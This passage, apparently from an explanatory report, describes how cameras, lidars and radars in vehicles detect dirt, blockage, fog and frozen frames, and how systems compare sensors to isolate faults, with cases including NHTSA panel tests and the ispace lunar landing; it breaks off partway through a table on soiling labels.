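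The speed and extent of a change help narrow down its cause. Dusk lowers the brightness over many minutes. A splash of mud changes only one region between two frames. A tunnel changes the whole image at once, and the change reverses at the exit.

A single score for the whole frame is nearly useless for detecting dirt. If a program divides the picture into 100 tiles, each with a blur score of 400, and mud reduces five of them to 10, the score in those five tiles falls by 97.5%. The average for the frame falls by only about 5%, to 380.5, a change that could easily come from turning into another street.

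Each tile needs its own limit, because the sky has less texture than the road and lenses darken towards the edge of the picture. Scoring tiles separately also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If each of the 100 tiles has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a given frame, about one frame in ten will contain at least one. Requiring the same tile to fail for several seconds removes many of these false alarms but delays genuine warnings. Partly for this reason, developers also train networks to recognise dirt directly.

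### Frozen frames

The stalled camera from the Thursday example passes every test of picture quality because its old frame was a good one. A simple check is to have the sensor number each frame as it captures it and send that number with the picture. If the number repeats, the frame is old, and if it skips ahead, frames are missing. A timestamp from the sensor's clock also reveals a picture that arrives late. Both must come from the sensor itself, because a program later in the pipeline that numbers outgoing frames will give a new number to an old copy.

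A checksum is a short number calculated from all the pixel values in a frame. The receiver can detect a frozen image by checking whether consecutive frames have the same checksum. Shot noise makes it practically impossible for two live frames to match in every pixel, even when the car and everything around it are still. Engineers also use checksums to find transmission damage, by having the sender attach one to each frame and the receiver recalculate it. This check doesn't detect a freeze, because an undamaged copy of an old frame passes.

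Two different frames share a 32-bit checksum by chance about once in 4.3 billion comparisons, or once in four and a half years at 30 frames a second. Requiring two matches in a row makes the risk negligible. Complete darkness is a more likely cause of false alarms, because live frames are identical if the processor sets every pixel to zero. The same can happen when every pixel saturates. Checking raw data helps in the dark because many sensors add a small offset that keeps the noise visible.

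Comparing each frame only with the previous one would miss a fault that repeats a loop of several frames, so the receiver should keep the checksums from the past few seconds. If only part of the sensor is stuck, separate checksums for horizontal strips can detect it. Compression can give two copies of a frame slightly different pixel values, which makes their checksums differ. The remaining sign of a fault is then a picture that stays still while the wheels turn.

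Developers can test such checks with Possenti and colleagues' fault-insertion program, which has 41 routines for cameras and labels each frame with its fault. They can then count how many frozen frames a check catches and how many good frames it rejects.

### Laboratory standards for cameras

EMVA 1288, a European Machine Vision Association standard, describes how to measure an image sensor. A laboratory illuminates the sensor evenly, takes pairs of images at increasing exposures and plots the variance of the pixel values against their mean. Because the variance of shot noise equals the number of electrons, the slope is the number of grey levels each electron adds. The variance in darkness measures the noise of the electronics.

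The standard also covers dynamic range, the ratio of the saturation signal to the weakest signal the sensor can register, where the SNR is 1. A sensor that saturates at 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 5 electrons reaches an SNR of 1 at about 5.5 electrons, so its dynamic range is about 1,800 to 1. If recognising an object requires an SNR of 10, the weakest usable signal is about 121 electrons and the range falls to 83 to 1. IEEE asks for dynamic range to be defined in this second way, with a minimum SNR suited to the task. The white paper also notes that standards such as EMVA 1288 usually describe single components, whereas a vehicle needs a measure for the whole chain from windscreen to finished image.

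The P2020 working group, which produced the white paper, began in 2016. IEEE approved the group's standard, IEEE 2020-2024, in December 2024 and published it in March 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 standard* lists seven performance indicators: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (a measure of sharpness), flicker and contrast. Test laboratories measure them with charts and lamps, which a car on the road does not have.

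The group's best-known idea is contrast detection probability (CDP), which Geese, Seger and Paolillo proposed in *Detection Probabilities* (2018) to predict camera performance for safety-critical uses. CDP is calculated from two patches with a known contrast. Noise makes the measured contrast vary between pairs of pixels, one from each patch. CDP is the share of pairs whose measured contrast lies between a lower and an upper bound that the engineer chooses around the true value.

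In the windscreen example, the true Weber contrast is 20%. With bounds of 10% and 30% and the same 10 electrons per unit of luminance, CDP is about 95% through clean glass. The stray light lowers the average measured contrast to 1.8%, far below the lower bound, and CDP drops almost to zero. CDP therefore responds to the glare even though the glare improves the SNR.

Image Engineering measured contrast detection probability (CDP) on several cameras to help validate the draft IEEE P2020 standard. It showed each camera six light boxes at 216 intensities, covering luminances from about 0.005 to 50,000 candelas per square metre, and compared randomly chosen pixels from different patches. For a camera that used a single exposure, CDP was high in bright scenes, low in dim ones and zero once the pixels saturated. Lens flare spoiled some measurements, which would have had to be repeated with the equipment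 in a different position. The company sells the test stand, and its account presents the results in colour charts, without a table of values for each camera. P2020 has since renamed the measure contrast transfer accuracy, and Image Engineering's *IEEE-2020 Standard Testing* lists it under that name as part of the published standard.

Jenkin (2020), in *Fast Prediction of Contrast Detection Probability*, used a faster way of calculating CDP and discovered a weakness in the measure. Darkening the darker of two patches raises the contrast but also the relative noise in that patch, so two pairs of patches with different contrasts can have the same CDP. CDP is also calculated without an object detector. It shows whether a camera reproduces a contrast, and object detection may require more or less than that.

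### Do sharper cameras give better detection?

Factories commonly test each finished camera by its modulation transfer function (MTF), the fraction of contrast it preserves at each level of detail. A camera passes if its MTF exceeds a fixed limit. Müller and Braun (2023), in *MTF as a performance indicator for AI algorithms?*, found that strong optical errors clearly reduced the algorithms' performance, but they found no satisfactory correlation between MTF and performance for the subtle differences between cameras on a production line. This casts doubt on the fixed limits.

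*Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) explains why the modulation transfer function (MTF) at a single frequency can be a poor guide to AI performance, measured as how accurately a network assigned every pixel to a class such as road or car. The MTF at half the Nyquist frequency, where one light and one dark stripe together cover four pixels, had a correlation of 0.54 with that accuracy, compared with 0.75 for the better optical measures. When optical errors are small, the MTF declines steadily towards finer detail, so one point represents the rest of the curve quite well. When errors are severe, the curve can fall and rise again, which makes a single point misleading. According to the paper, optical errors in cars are typically large enough to cause this problem. The area under the whole curve was more reliable.

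*Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (Wolf, 2023) shows mathematically that a windscreen has no meaningful modulation transfer function (MTF) of its own, because it forms a single optical system with the camera behind it. A camera and a windscreen that pass separate tests may therefore still perform badly together.

Noise and blur also interact. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) varied resolution, blur and noise in simulated overhead images of ships and ran three small detectors on them. Small to moderate degradation caused no sudden breakdown. The detectors failed most consistently when severe blur and severe noise occurred together, which reduced accuracy more than either did alone. Their responses to degradation were nonlinear and differed between detectors. A monitor with separate limits for blur and noise could pass an image that is just within both limits but too degraded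 for reliable detection.

### Do quality scores predict missed objects?

A no-reference score rates image quality as a single number without an undamaged copy for comparison, so in principle it can run on live frames. The best-known examples are BRISQUE and NIQE. Both subtract the local average from each pixel and divide by the local contrast. In undistorted photographs, the resulting values have a characteristic, roughly bell-shaped distribution, and blur, noise and compression change its shape.

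BRISQUE is trained on human ratings to convert these changes into an estimate of how people would rate the picture. NIQE measures how far the picture's statistics lie from those of a set of good photographs, without training on ratings, but its developers also judged it by how well it agreed with human opinion. Dividing by local contrast can also cancel much of a uniform loss of contrast, the effect that hid the car in front of the tunnel.

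A picture that looks better to people isn't necessarily better for a detector. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) added fog to images of drones and then used software to remove it. The fog mainly caused missed drones, with few additional false detections. Removing the fog recovered some of the missed drones, but detection didn't always improve as much as the images' appearance did, perhaps because the software also altered the outlines of objects.

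A different approach compares a damaged image with its original. In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) compressed 2,126 road images to varying degrees and matched them with computer-generated versions of the same scenes. Of the measures they tested, LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images, correlated best with changes in detection. LPIPS needs the undamaged original, so a car cannot use it on a live frame. The study also treated the detector's output on the original image as correct, so an object it missed in both versions did not count as a miss.

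The most direct test on pedestrians comes from Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*. They calculated twelve simple properties of each image, including sharpness, contrast, signal-to-noise ratio and the shares of very bright and very dark pixels. They then trained a small network on a large set of American driving images to learn which combinations of these properties were common. The network gives each new image a score, *L*, that is low when its combination is unusual.

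In a trial with five images, the score responded to all six kinds of artificial damage: darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a defective shutter. When the researchers replaced the twelve properties with features from a standard image-recognition network, they could not reliably detect any of the six. However, the score also responds to unfamiliar images. Undamaged images from a driving simulator scored clearly lower than real American ones.

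Kees and colleagues then ran two pedestrian detectors. At a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7, YOLOv11 found on average 42.8% of the pedestrians in a frame. Its recall tended to be lower on images with lower quality scores, but its precision on those images was high, so its errors there were mainly missed pedestrians and seldom false detections. They show this in a plot without a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

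Their remedy is to lower the threshold when the image looks poor:

threshold = ½ tanh(0.15 × (*L* − 33)) + ½, with a maximum of 0.7

At *L* = 33, the threshold is 0.5. At *L* = 20, it is about 0.02, so the detector reports almost every candidate.

| Detector | Threshold | Average recall per frame | Average precision per frame |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| YOLOv11 | Fixed | 42.8% | 99.6% |
| YOLOv11 | Adjusted | 47.4% | 98.4% |
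| DETR | Fixed | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| DETR | Adjusted | 62.7% | 34.9% |

The gain is modest, and YOLOv11 still misses more than half of the pedestrians per frame. Some of the gain may have little to do with image quality. The researchers set the value of 33 near the median of the training images, so even an ordinary image gets a threshold well below 0.7, and the comparison doesn't show what a lower fixed threshold would have achieved. They also note that their scores cover the whole frame, although the quality of the region around a pedestrian may matter more. For a completely ruined image, their system would always report a pedestrian, so the car would never drive.

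In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) estimate how a particular detector performs under the current conditions instead of measuring general image quality. They applied 17 kinds of degradation at several strengths to photographs of people and measured the precision and recall of a small YOLOv10 detector at every confidence threshold. The threshold that best balanced the two was about 0.27 for clean images and about 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. Knowing that two degradations belonged to the same family, such as blur or noise, gave almost no help in predicting whether they affected the detector similarly.

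They then trained a second network to estimate these curves from the detector's internal response to a single unlabelled image. Its average error on the precision-recall curve was 0.054, compared with 0.128 for a guess that ignored the image. Using the estimate to choose a threshold raised the average F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.641 to 0.660. The best possible threshold for each condition would have given 0.662. These results come from artificial degradations, mostly the same kinds the network had seen in training.

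An estimate of this kind could supply the detection probability *d* in the calculation for an empty road. With a *d* of 95% and a 1% chance of a blinded sensor, one empty frame lowered the probability of an object from 10% to about 0.7%. If the monitor detected conditions in which the detector finds only half of all objects, the same frame would lower it only to 5.3%, assuming the same chance of blindness. However, the estimate is an average for the condition, so it cannot be used to tell whether a particular frame contains a missed pedestrian. Measurements of blur, exposure, contrast and noise would also not predict the misses that Zlotnikov and colleagues produced by changing the background.

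## How lidar and radar check themselves, and how sensors are checked against each other

Unlike a camera recording sunlight, a lidar or radar emits its own signal, so its software has a record of when each pulse left and how strong it was. The software can use this record to work out which echoes a healthy sensor should receive from its own window, the road and other surfaces whose position it can predict. The absence of one of these echoes is evidence of a fault or bad conditions.

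### Echoes from the lidar's window and from the road

The lidar's window reflects a small part of every outgoing laser pulse. If the window is 5 centimetres from the laser, this reflection arrives after about a third of a nanosecond, long before any echo from the road. The lidar can store the reflection's normal strength and compare later reflections with it. Dirt usually makes the reflection stronger by scattering more light back.

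A smooth film of water can weaken the reflection from the sensor's window. The outer surface of an uncoated plastic window with a refractive index of 1.58 reflects about 5% of the light. Water has an index of 1.33, between those of plastic and air, so a film of it cuts the reflection to just under 3%. The software therefore has to treat either a stronger or a weaker reflection as a warning sign.

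*Contaminations on lidar sensor covers* (2022) describes tests of two lidars with dew, dirt, artificial dirt, foam, water and oil on their covers. On the RIEGL LD05-A20, a single-beam lidar, dew, artificial dirt and foam caused unwanted reflections at the cover. Dew, foam, or artificial dirt over the whole transmitter could blind this lidar completely. Dew almost completely blinded the Ouster OS1-64, a spinning lidar for vehicles. Different contaminants caused different combinations of symptoms, so a program might be able to tell the contaminants apart.

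The road provides a second set of expected echoes. If a lidar sits 1.8 metres above a flat road, a beam pointing two degrees down should return an echo from about 52 metres away. If the road echoes disappear while the reflection from the window grows, something is probably covering the window. Missing road echoes alone are weaker evidence, because the same beam can miss the road where it falls away beyond the crest of a hill.

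The share of pulses that return no echo is another useful measure, but its normal value depends on the surroundings. It is low in a narrow street and high in open country, where many beams go into the sky. The total also hides small faults, since losing one laser in a 128-laser unit removes less than 1% of the pulses. Counting echoes separately for each laser makes the fault obvious. In a typical spinning lidar, each laser has a fixed vertical angle, so a dead one leaves a gap all the way round at that angle. Mud on a fixed outer cover leaves a gap in one direction across several lasers. Both gaps stay in the same place relative to the sensor as the car moves.

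### Why a missing laser echo is ambiguous

Open sky returns no echo because it contains nothing to reflect the pulse. A wet road can act as a mirror and reflect the light away from the car. Fog scatters light out of the beam on the way out and on the way back, and a dead emitter sends no light. In each case, the point cloud lacks a point, and an attacker's laser can also remove points.

Dark surfaces often cause missing lidar echoes in clear weather. A black surface that reflects 5% of the light returns a sixteenth as much as a white one that reflects 80%. The echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, so the lidar loses the black surface at a quarter of the distance at which it loses the white one.

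Other measurements can narrow down the cause. A small light detector inside the housing can confirm that the lidar emitted each pulse. On a wet road, kerbs and posts still return echoes even if the tarmac does not. Fog scatters some light straight back, which can produce weak echoes close to the car, while nearby objects remain detectable. The software can use the beam's angle to identify sky, although a black lorry tall enough to fill the same part of the view would be hard to tell apart from it.

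### Telling fog from a dirty window

Fog, unlike dirt on the sensor, weakens an echo more the farther it travels. In the fog formula of Possenti and colleagues, an echo from distance *r* keeps a share exp(−2α*r*) of its strength, where α is the fog density, also called the extinction coefficient. With an α of 0.03 per metre, or a visibility of about 130 metres, an echo from 50 metres away keeps exp(−3), or about 5%, of its strength.

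A dirty lidar window that lets through 22% of the light in each direction leaves about 5% of the echo. The window removes the same share at every distance, whereas fog removes more the farther the light travels.

| Distance to the object | Echo left in fog | Echo left behind the dirty window |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 m | 55% | 5% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 5% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 5% |

A program can tell fog from a dirty lidar window by measuring echoes from known surfaces at several distances. It plots the natural logarithm of each echo's strength, as a share of its normal strength, against distance. Fog gives a line that slopes downwards at a rate of 2α, where α is the fog's extinction coefficient, and a dirty window gives a flat line below the normal level. The program can't tell the two apart with echoes from only one distance. The method also depends on how well the program predicts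 normal echo strength, which is difficult when rain has changed how the road reflects light.

The same figures can be used to calculate how far the lidar can still detect an object. Suppose it can detect a certain large object up to 200 metres away in clear air with a clean window. In the fog, that limit falls to about 48 metres, the distance *r* at which *r* × exp(α*r*) equals 200. Behind the dirty window, it falls to about 45 metres. A system that estimated this limit could treat everything beyond it as unknown instead of empty.

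### Measurements with damaged lidar covers

In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) measured such losses for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration on a test track. They placed damaged or coated acrylic panels in front of several lidars and counted the points that came back from a car ahead. With the car 13 metres away, a heavily sandblasted panel reduced a 128-beam lidar's count from 2,050 points to 62, and the points' average intensity from 24.1 to 4.9.

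Other panels had less effect. At the same distance, a solid-state lidar, which has no large rotating parts, recorded 425 points through a thick layer of sealant, down from 666. Even light sandblasting reduced its points from about 270 to 150 at 20 metres.

A monitor checking for such losses would have to allow for a lot of normal variation. The solid-state lidar returned 666 points in one clean run and 495 in another, with the car about 13 metres away in both. The count also did not fall steadily with heavier layers of sealant. The lidar returned 428 points with a light layer, 454 with a medium layer and 303 with a heavy one, compared with 495 in the second clean run.

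Average intensity can also mislead. The weakest echoes disappear first, so the average of the rest can rise or hold steady while the lidar loses much of the car. With the heavy sealant, the average intensity was 27.2, higher than the 24.9 with the medium layer, even though a third of the points had gone. Systems therefore need to count the echoes as well as measure their average intensity.

Stowe and colleagues used satellite positioning to locate the other car and then counted the lidar points around it. A detector in traffic is not given the car's position, so their counts do not show when it would miss the car. The 62 remaining points might be enough for one detector and too few for another.

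Some lidars already report how dirty their covers are. *Maximize sensor availability with picoScan100 contamination indication*, from the German sensor manufacturer SICK, describes a lidar that rates its cover as clean, slightly contaminated or heavily contaminated. SICK presents this as a way to schedule cleaning and gives no error rates. In *Classification of LIDAR Sensor Contaminations with Deep Neural Networks*, James, Puhlfürst and colleagues (2018) used neural networks to classify the contamination. They note that underestimating a lidar's performance means discarding reliable data, while overestimating it creates a safety risk.

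### How a radar detects that something covers it

The simplest test for a blocked radar reports a blockage if the radar detects no objects for long enough. A clean radar can fail this test on a desert road or a causeway across water, where there may be no vehicles, barriers or signs for several minutes. Flat sand and calm water also reflect most of the radar signal away from the car. As in the earlier calculation for a quiet road, a lack of detections is weak evidence of a blockage where detections are normally rare.

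Engineers can also use signals too weak to count as objects to check whether a radar is working. A working receiver always records some noise, and in most places it also records clutter, the weak echoes from the road surface, grass and roadside structures. If the noise disappears, the receiver has probably failed. If the noise is normal but the clutter is missing, the radar's signal may not be getting out or back.

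The speed of the car shows where to look for the clutter. Because the car moves towards a stationary surface, the echo from that surface comes back at a slightly higher frequency, an effect called the Doppler shift. For a car travelling at speed *v*, the shift is

2*v* × cos θ / λ

where θ is the angle between the surface and the direction of travel, and λ is the wavelength. At 90 kilometres per hour, a 77-gigahertz radar receives echoes from the road straight ahead with a shift of about 12.8 kilohertz. For a barrier at an angle of 60 degrees, the shift is half as large.

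A patent application by Lajiness, Alland and Searcy (2002), *Apparatus And Method For Detecting Radar Obstruction*, describes a test for the clutter peak near the frequency that matches the car's speed. Millar and Insana (2018) also use angle in *System and method for detecting blockage in an automotive radar*, a patent owned by the supplier Valeo. Their system judges blockage from the clutter ridge, the curve that echoes from stationary structures form when plotted by angle and Doppler shift. Both methods work only when the car is moving, because at a standstill all stationary surfaces have a Doppler shift of zero and their echoes mix with the reflection from the car's own bumper.

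In *Millimeter Wave Radar Occlusion Detection Based on Spectral Estimation*, Wang, Long and Gong (2023) remove detected objects from the data, estimate the power of the remaining background, and use the distribution of this power over time to judge whether the radar is blocked. Their method was right in more than 70% of cases within 10 seconds and in at least 90% within 100 seconds, during which a car travelling at 90 kilometres per hour covers 2.5 kilometres.

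If blockages are rare, most warnings would be false. For example, if the method correctly identifies 90% of blocked radars and 90% of clear ones, and 1% of radars are blocked, only about one warning in twelve would be correct.

Roadside objects that repeat at intervals can serve as reference targets for radar. In *Statistical Approach for Automotive Radar Self-Diagnostics*, Petrov, Krasnov and Yarovoy propose using lampposts, and their method accounts for water or dirt on the bumper. Lampposts differ, so a weak echo from one post may not mean the radar is degraded, but an average over many posts is more reliable. If the echoes from individual posts vary by 5 decibels, the average of 25 independent posts varies by 1 decibel. With a post every 40 metres, the car has to drive about a kilometre to collect those echoes. The method does not work on roads without lampposts.

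Drivers of some cars have to provide the radar's reference targets by driving in traffic. Ford's manual for the 2015 Fusion Energi describes two radars behind the rear bumper and a blockage warning. If the warning appears when the bumper is clean, the manual advises driving in normal traffic for a few minutes so that the radar can detect passing vehicles and clear the warning. *System Sensors*, part of another Ford manual, says that false blockage warnings occur, though rarely, and that the radar misses more objects just before the system recognises a blockage. Detection is therefore unreliable for a period before the driver is warned.

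### Covered radars in production cars

Stowe and colleagues also tested radars behind plastic panels coated with asphalt material, epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, spruce needles, or body filler with aluminium mesh. The coatings represented road grime and poor repairs. Several reduced the number of echoes from a car within 45 metres, especially for radars that output unprocessed points.

Covering the radar could either lower or raise the average strength of its echoes. In one fast test, a short-range 24-gigahertz radar with no cover averaged about −6 decibels relative to a one-square-metre reflector. A medium layer of filler and mesh lowered the average to about −18 decibels, a sixteenth of the uncovered value, while a light layer of spruce needles raised it to about +8 decibels, 25 times the uncovered value. The researchers suggest that, as with the lidars, the weak echoes had disappeared,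 leaving only the strong ones in the average. A blockage test that checked only whether the average was too low would have missed the needles.

The researchers then put the panels in front of the radars of three production cars and drove the cars at 25 miles per hour towards a soft dummy car. Each car's forward camera stayed clear. In one car, the collision warning and automatic emergency braking both failed with 6 of the 14 panels tested. Both systems worked in the other two cars with all 15 panels. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from a moving car ahead, worked in all three cars throughout.

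The cars' warnings did not match these results well. When the researchers retested the first car with the heaviest layer of steel-reinforced epoxy, it took about three runs, or 15 minutes, to report a fault, and then switched off cruise control and emergency braking. Its emergency braking had therefore stopped working well before its driver would have learned of the problem. This delay comes from one repeat test of one car, and much of the 15 minutes was probably spent between runs, so it is not a typical delay for ordinary driving. Another car reported faults during the tests even though its braking still worked, and the third never reported one.

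The tests also show that a second sensor does not always help. All three cars combined camera and radar data, but a clear camera did not keep emergency braking working in the first car. The benefit depends on how the software combines data from the two sensors.

### Safety laser scanners around machinery

Factories use a stricter solution, the safety laser scanner, which monitors the floor around a robot or press and stops the machine when a person enters the protected area. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61496-3 covers these devices.

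SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) describes a typical model, a lidar whose rotating mirror sweeps infrared pulses across a flat 190-degree sector. The scanner can protect an area with a radius of up to 4, 5.5 or 7 metres, depending on the version. If it detects an object in this area, it switches off its safety outputs, which stops the machine. The machine can run only while the outputs are on, so a power failure or a broken cable also stops it.

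The scanner also measures contamination on its front window. SICK warns users not to put a transparent screen in front of the scanner if this would bypass the measurement, because dirt would then collect on a surface that the scanner does not check. According to another SICK manual, the scanner first displays a warning that the window needs cleaning, then switches to the off state if the contamination gets worse.

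Scanners of this type can also carry an internal reference target. The mirror in SICK's scanner faces the housing for 170 degrees of every turn, which leaves room for a small target at a known distance. An echo from the target with the correct strength and delay shows that the laser, the receiver and the clock are working. This pulse does not pass through the front window, so the window needs its own test.

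A third check uses the surroundings. The installer can store the outline of a wall or floor behind the protected area as a reference contour. The scanner should receive an echo from this contour at a known distance in every direction it monitors. If a person stands in the way, the echo comes from too close. If something blocks the window or the scanner has moved, the contour is missing or in the wrong place. The scanner switches the machine off in all these cases, so it does not need to distinguish between them.

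Omron, another manufacturer, calls this reference boundary monitoring. According to its data sheet, IEC 61496-3 requires it when people approach at more than 30 degrees to the plane that the scanner monitors. A typical example is a scanner that monitors a vertical plane across an entrance. If a knock tilts the scanner, the plane may no longer cover the entrance, and a person could walk through undetected. The scanner can detect the tilt because its measured distance to the floor or door frame changes.

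### Why reference contours work poorly on the road

In a fixed cell, an echo from the wall is positive evidence that the space in front of it is clear. A car has no such wall, because its background changes from one frame to the next and many of its beams point into open sky. The S3000 manual lists industrial trucks among the scanner's uses, but a moving truck would also lack a fixed contour.

A car can use a detailed map to predict echoes from bridges and buildings. To do this, it must know its position accurately, and if it calculates that position from the lidar being checked, a fault in the lidar can affect both the prediction and the measurement. Roadworks and parked vehicles also make a working sensor's readings differ from the map. In fields or on a straight desert road, the map may contain nothing to check the sensor against.

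Distance is another difference, as with the nearby post in the earlier fog example. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres weakens an echo from 7 metres away, the edge of the largest area the scanner protects, to about a third of its strength in clear air. It weakens an echo from 50 metres away to only 0.04%.

A press and a car also need different responses to a fault. Stopping a press is safe and loses some production, but a car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a collision, so its designers cannot make it stop at every missing echo. The system has to work out what is wrong and how much the car can still detect.

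### Comparing one sensor with another

A second sensor can provide some of the expectations that a fixed background provides in a factory. Suppose a radar has tracked a car 40 metres ahead, and the distance is shrinking by 10 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the tracking program predicts that the lidar will measure a distance of 39 metres. It compares this prediction, *ẑ*, with the measurement, *z*, by calculating:

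|*z* − *ẑ*| / σ

Here σ is the usual standard deviation of the difference. If σ is 0.3 metres, a measurement of 39.2 metres is well within normal variation, but one of 45 metres is 20 standard deviations away. Many programs reject measurements beyond about three standard deviations.

If the lidar doesn't detect the car, there is no distance to compare, so the program has to count the misses. A lidar that detects such a car in 95% of frames would miss it three times in a row about once in 8,000 attempts, if the misses were independent. A longer run of misses is a sign of a problem with the lidar, its view or the radar's track. The comparison works only where both sensors can view the same place. A radar behind the bumper and a lidar on the roof can disagree because a parked car hides a pedestrian from only one of them.

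When two sensors disagree, at least one sensor's output is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement does not show which. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote fails when the same cause affects two of the three, as fog does with a camera and a lidar.

In an invented example, a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians in clear air and 80% in dense fog, and their misses are independent within each condition. If 2% of encounters happen in dense fog, each sensor misses 6.5% of pedestrians on average. Multiplying the two averages gives an estimate that both sensors will miss the pedestrian in 0.42% of encounters. The true figure is 1.5%, more than three times as high, because about five-sixths of the joint misses happen in fog. In every joint miss, both sensors report an empty road, so a test that looks for disagreement between them passes.

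The same problem can arise when spray from a lorry covers several sensors or when they share a faulty power supply. Radar is useful in this comparison because fog affects it much less, although the panel tests showed that dirt or a poor repair can block it.

Many systems combine data from several sensors to reduce the effect of a fault in one of them. Possenti and colleagues note that this process, called fusion, does not in itself show which sensor is faulty or why. Such a system may keep working after it loses a sensor, and a fault in another could then leave it blind. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) therefore treats diagnosis as a separate task. The steps named in the title are noticing a fault, locating it, determining its type and restoring the function.

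### Radar as the reference for camera and lidar

*A Hybrid Fault Diagnosis Method for Autonomous Driving Sensing Systems* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that diagnoses faults in a camera and a lidar, using radar as the reference. According to Possenti and colleagues, Jin and his co-authors inserted corruptions and alignment errors into the camera and lidar data and assumed that the radar had no faults. Their method combines analytical redundancy, which compares measurements that should agree because they describe the same scene, with measures of information complexity, which respond to changes in the data itself. It then assigns the result to one of several predefined faults.

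Using radar as the reference makes sense in fog. If the radar detects a car but the camera and lidar both show an empty road, a majority vote favours the empty road, while a method that uses the radar as its reference flags the camera and lidar as possibly faulty. This approach fails if grime covers the radar. The radar then detects nothing, the other two sensors correctly detect a car, and the method cannot identify the radar as the faulty sensor. It would need a separate blockage test, such as the clutter measurements described above, before it could rely on the radar. The method also misclassifies any fault outside its predefined list, because it can only assign faults to the classes on that list.

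### Working out which part has failed

The method in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), by Antonante, Carlone and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does not require any one sensor to be free of faults. In one experiment, they ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on a simulated car with a lidar, a forward radar and two cameras. They monitored the obstacle detectors for lidar, camera and radar, and the program that combines their outputs. Comparing every pair of these four modules gives six tests. Each test checks for objects that are missing from one output, or that have different positions or classes in the two outputs.

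The researchers represent the modules, their possible faults and the tests in a diagnostic graph, which records the faults that could explain each test result. They call a system κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify all the faults when there are at most κ of them.

In a simplified version, suppose a pedestrian is present, and a test fails when one module reports the pedestrian and the other doesn't. If only the lidar detector misses the pedestrian, the three tests that involve it fail and the other three pass. No other single fault produces this pattern, so the system can identify the lidar detector as the cause.

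In fog, the lidar and camera detectors may both miss a pedestrian that the radar and the fusion program report. The lidar then agrees with the camera, the radar agrees with the fusion program, and the other four tests fail. The results would be the same on an empty road if the radar picked up a false echo and the fusion program accepted it. The six tests can identify any single fault, but they can't distinguish between these two pairs of faults.

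The result is worse if the fusion program follows the camera and lidar and also leaves out the pedestrian. Then only the three radar tests fail, so a program that always chose the explanation with the fewest faults would conclude that the radar was wrong and reject the only detector that had found the pedestrian. A probabilistic method can avoid this mistake if it assigns a high enough probability to joint misses by camera and lidar in fog. Someone has to estimate that probability from data collected in fog, and the system has to recognise when it is in fog.

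If the radar also misses the pedestrian, all six tests pass. The fusion program's matching output adds little evidence, because it is calculated from the other three outputs. Passing all six tests is evidence that no pedestrian is there only to the extent that at least one sensor would have detected a pedestrian under those conditions.

### When software rejects a working sensor

A comparison can also lead a system to discard correct data. This happened when the company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, according to its analysis of the flight data (ispace, 2023).

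The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 kilometres. On the way to the landing site, it flew over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the altitude measured by its sensors rose sharply. According to SpaceNews, these readings came from a laser rangefinder. The rise was real, because the ground had dropped away, but the readings differed from the software's own altitude estimate by more than the designers had expected. The software classified the sensor as faulty and rejected its readings from then on.

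ispace had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor gave a wrong altitude. Without the sensor's readings, the lander's estimate eventually reached zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel. ispace believes that it then fell to the surface.

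The comparison correctly detected a mismatch between the estimate and the measurement, but the software always treated the measurement as the error. Rejecting the sensor also removed the information that could have corrected the estimate. A filter can reduce this risk by increasing the uncertainty of its estimate while it rejects readings, so that it accepts larger differences as time passes. It can also check whether the rejected readings are consistent with one another. Readings from a faulty rangefinder may jump at random, whereas a working one above a crater floor gives a steady series that fits the lander's motion. Such consistency is a reason to question the estimate, but it isn't proof, because a sensor with a constant error also gives a steady series.

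ispace had simulated the landing many times before the flight. It had also changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and the simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route.

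## Trained detectors of dirty or blocked lenses, tested on labelled images

Besides using hand-built measures of blur and contrast, developers train neural networks to recognise dirt on a lens, using images in which people have marked it. Most of this work concerns surround-view cameras, usually four wide-angle cameras on the outside of a car that together cover its surroundings. These cameras are exposed to mud, spray and ice, whereas a forward camera normally sits behind the windscreen.

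Much of the research comes from Valeo, the supplier that owns one of the radar patents described earlier. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) defined two classes of dirt. A region is opaque if the dirt makes it impossible to tell what is behind it, and transparent if the image is blurred or distorted but the scene's colours still come through. The classes describe the effect on the image, whatever the substance, so a water drop can be opaque. Later Valeo papers add a semi-transparent class between the two.

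*SoildNet* (2019), which presents another soiling network, lists fog as a type of soiling, along with grass, raindrops, dirt and mud. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) treats bad weather as a related but different problem, because a cleaning system can remove dirt from a lens but not fog from the road.

### Labels for frames, tiles and pixels

Annotators draw a polygon around each dirty region and give it a class. A program can then convert the polygons into one label for the whole frame, a value for each tile of a grid, or a label for each pixel. The network learns to produce the same kind of output for new frames.

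| Output | Values per frame | Cost | Action it supports |
|---|---:|---|---|
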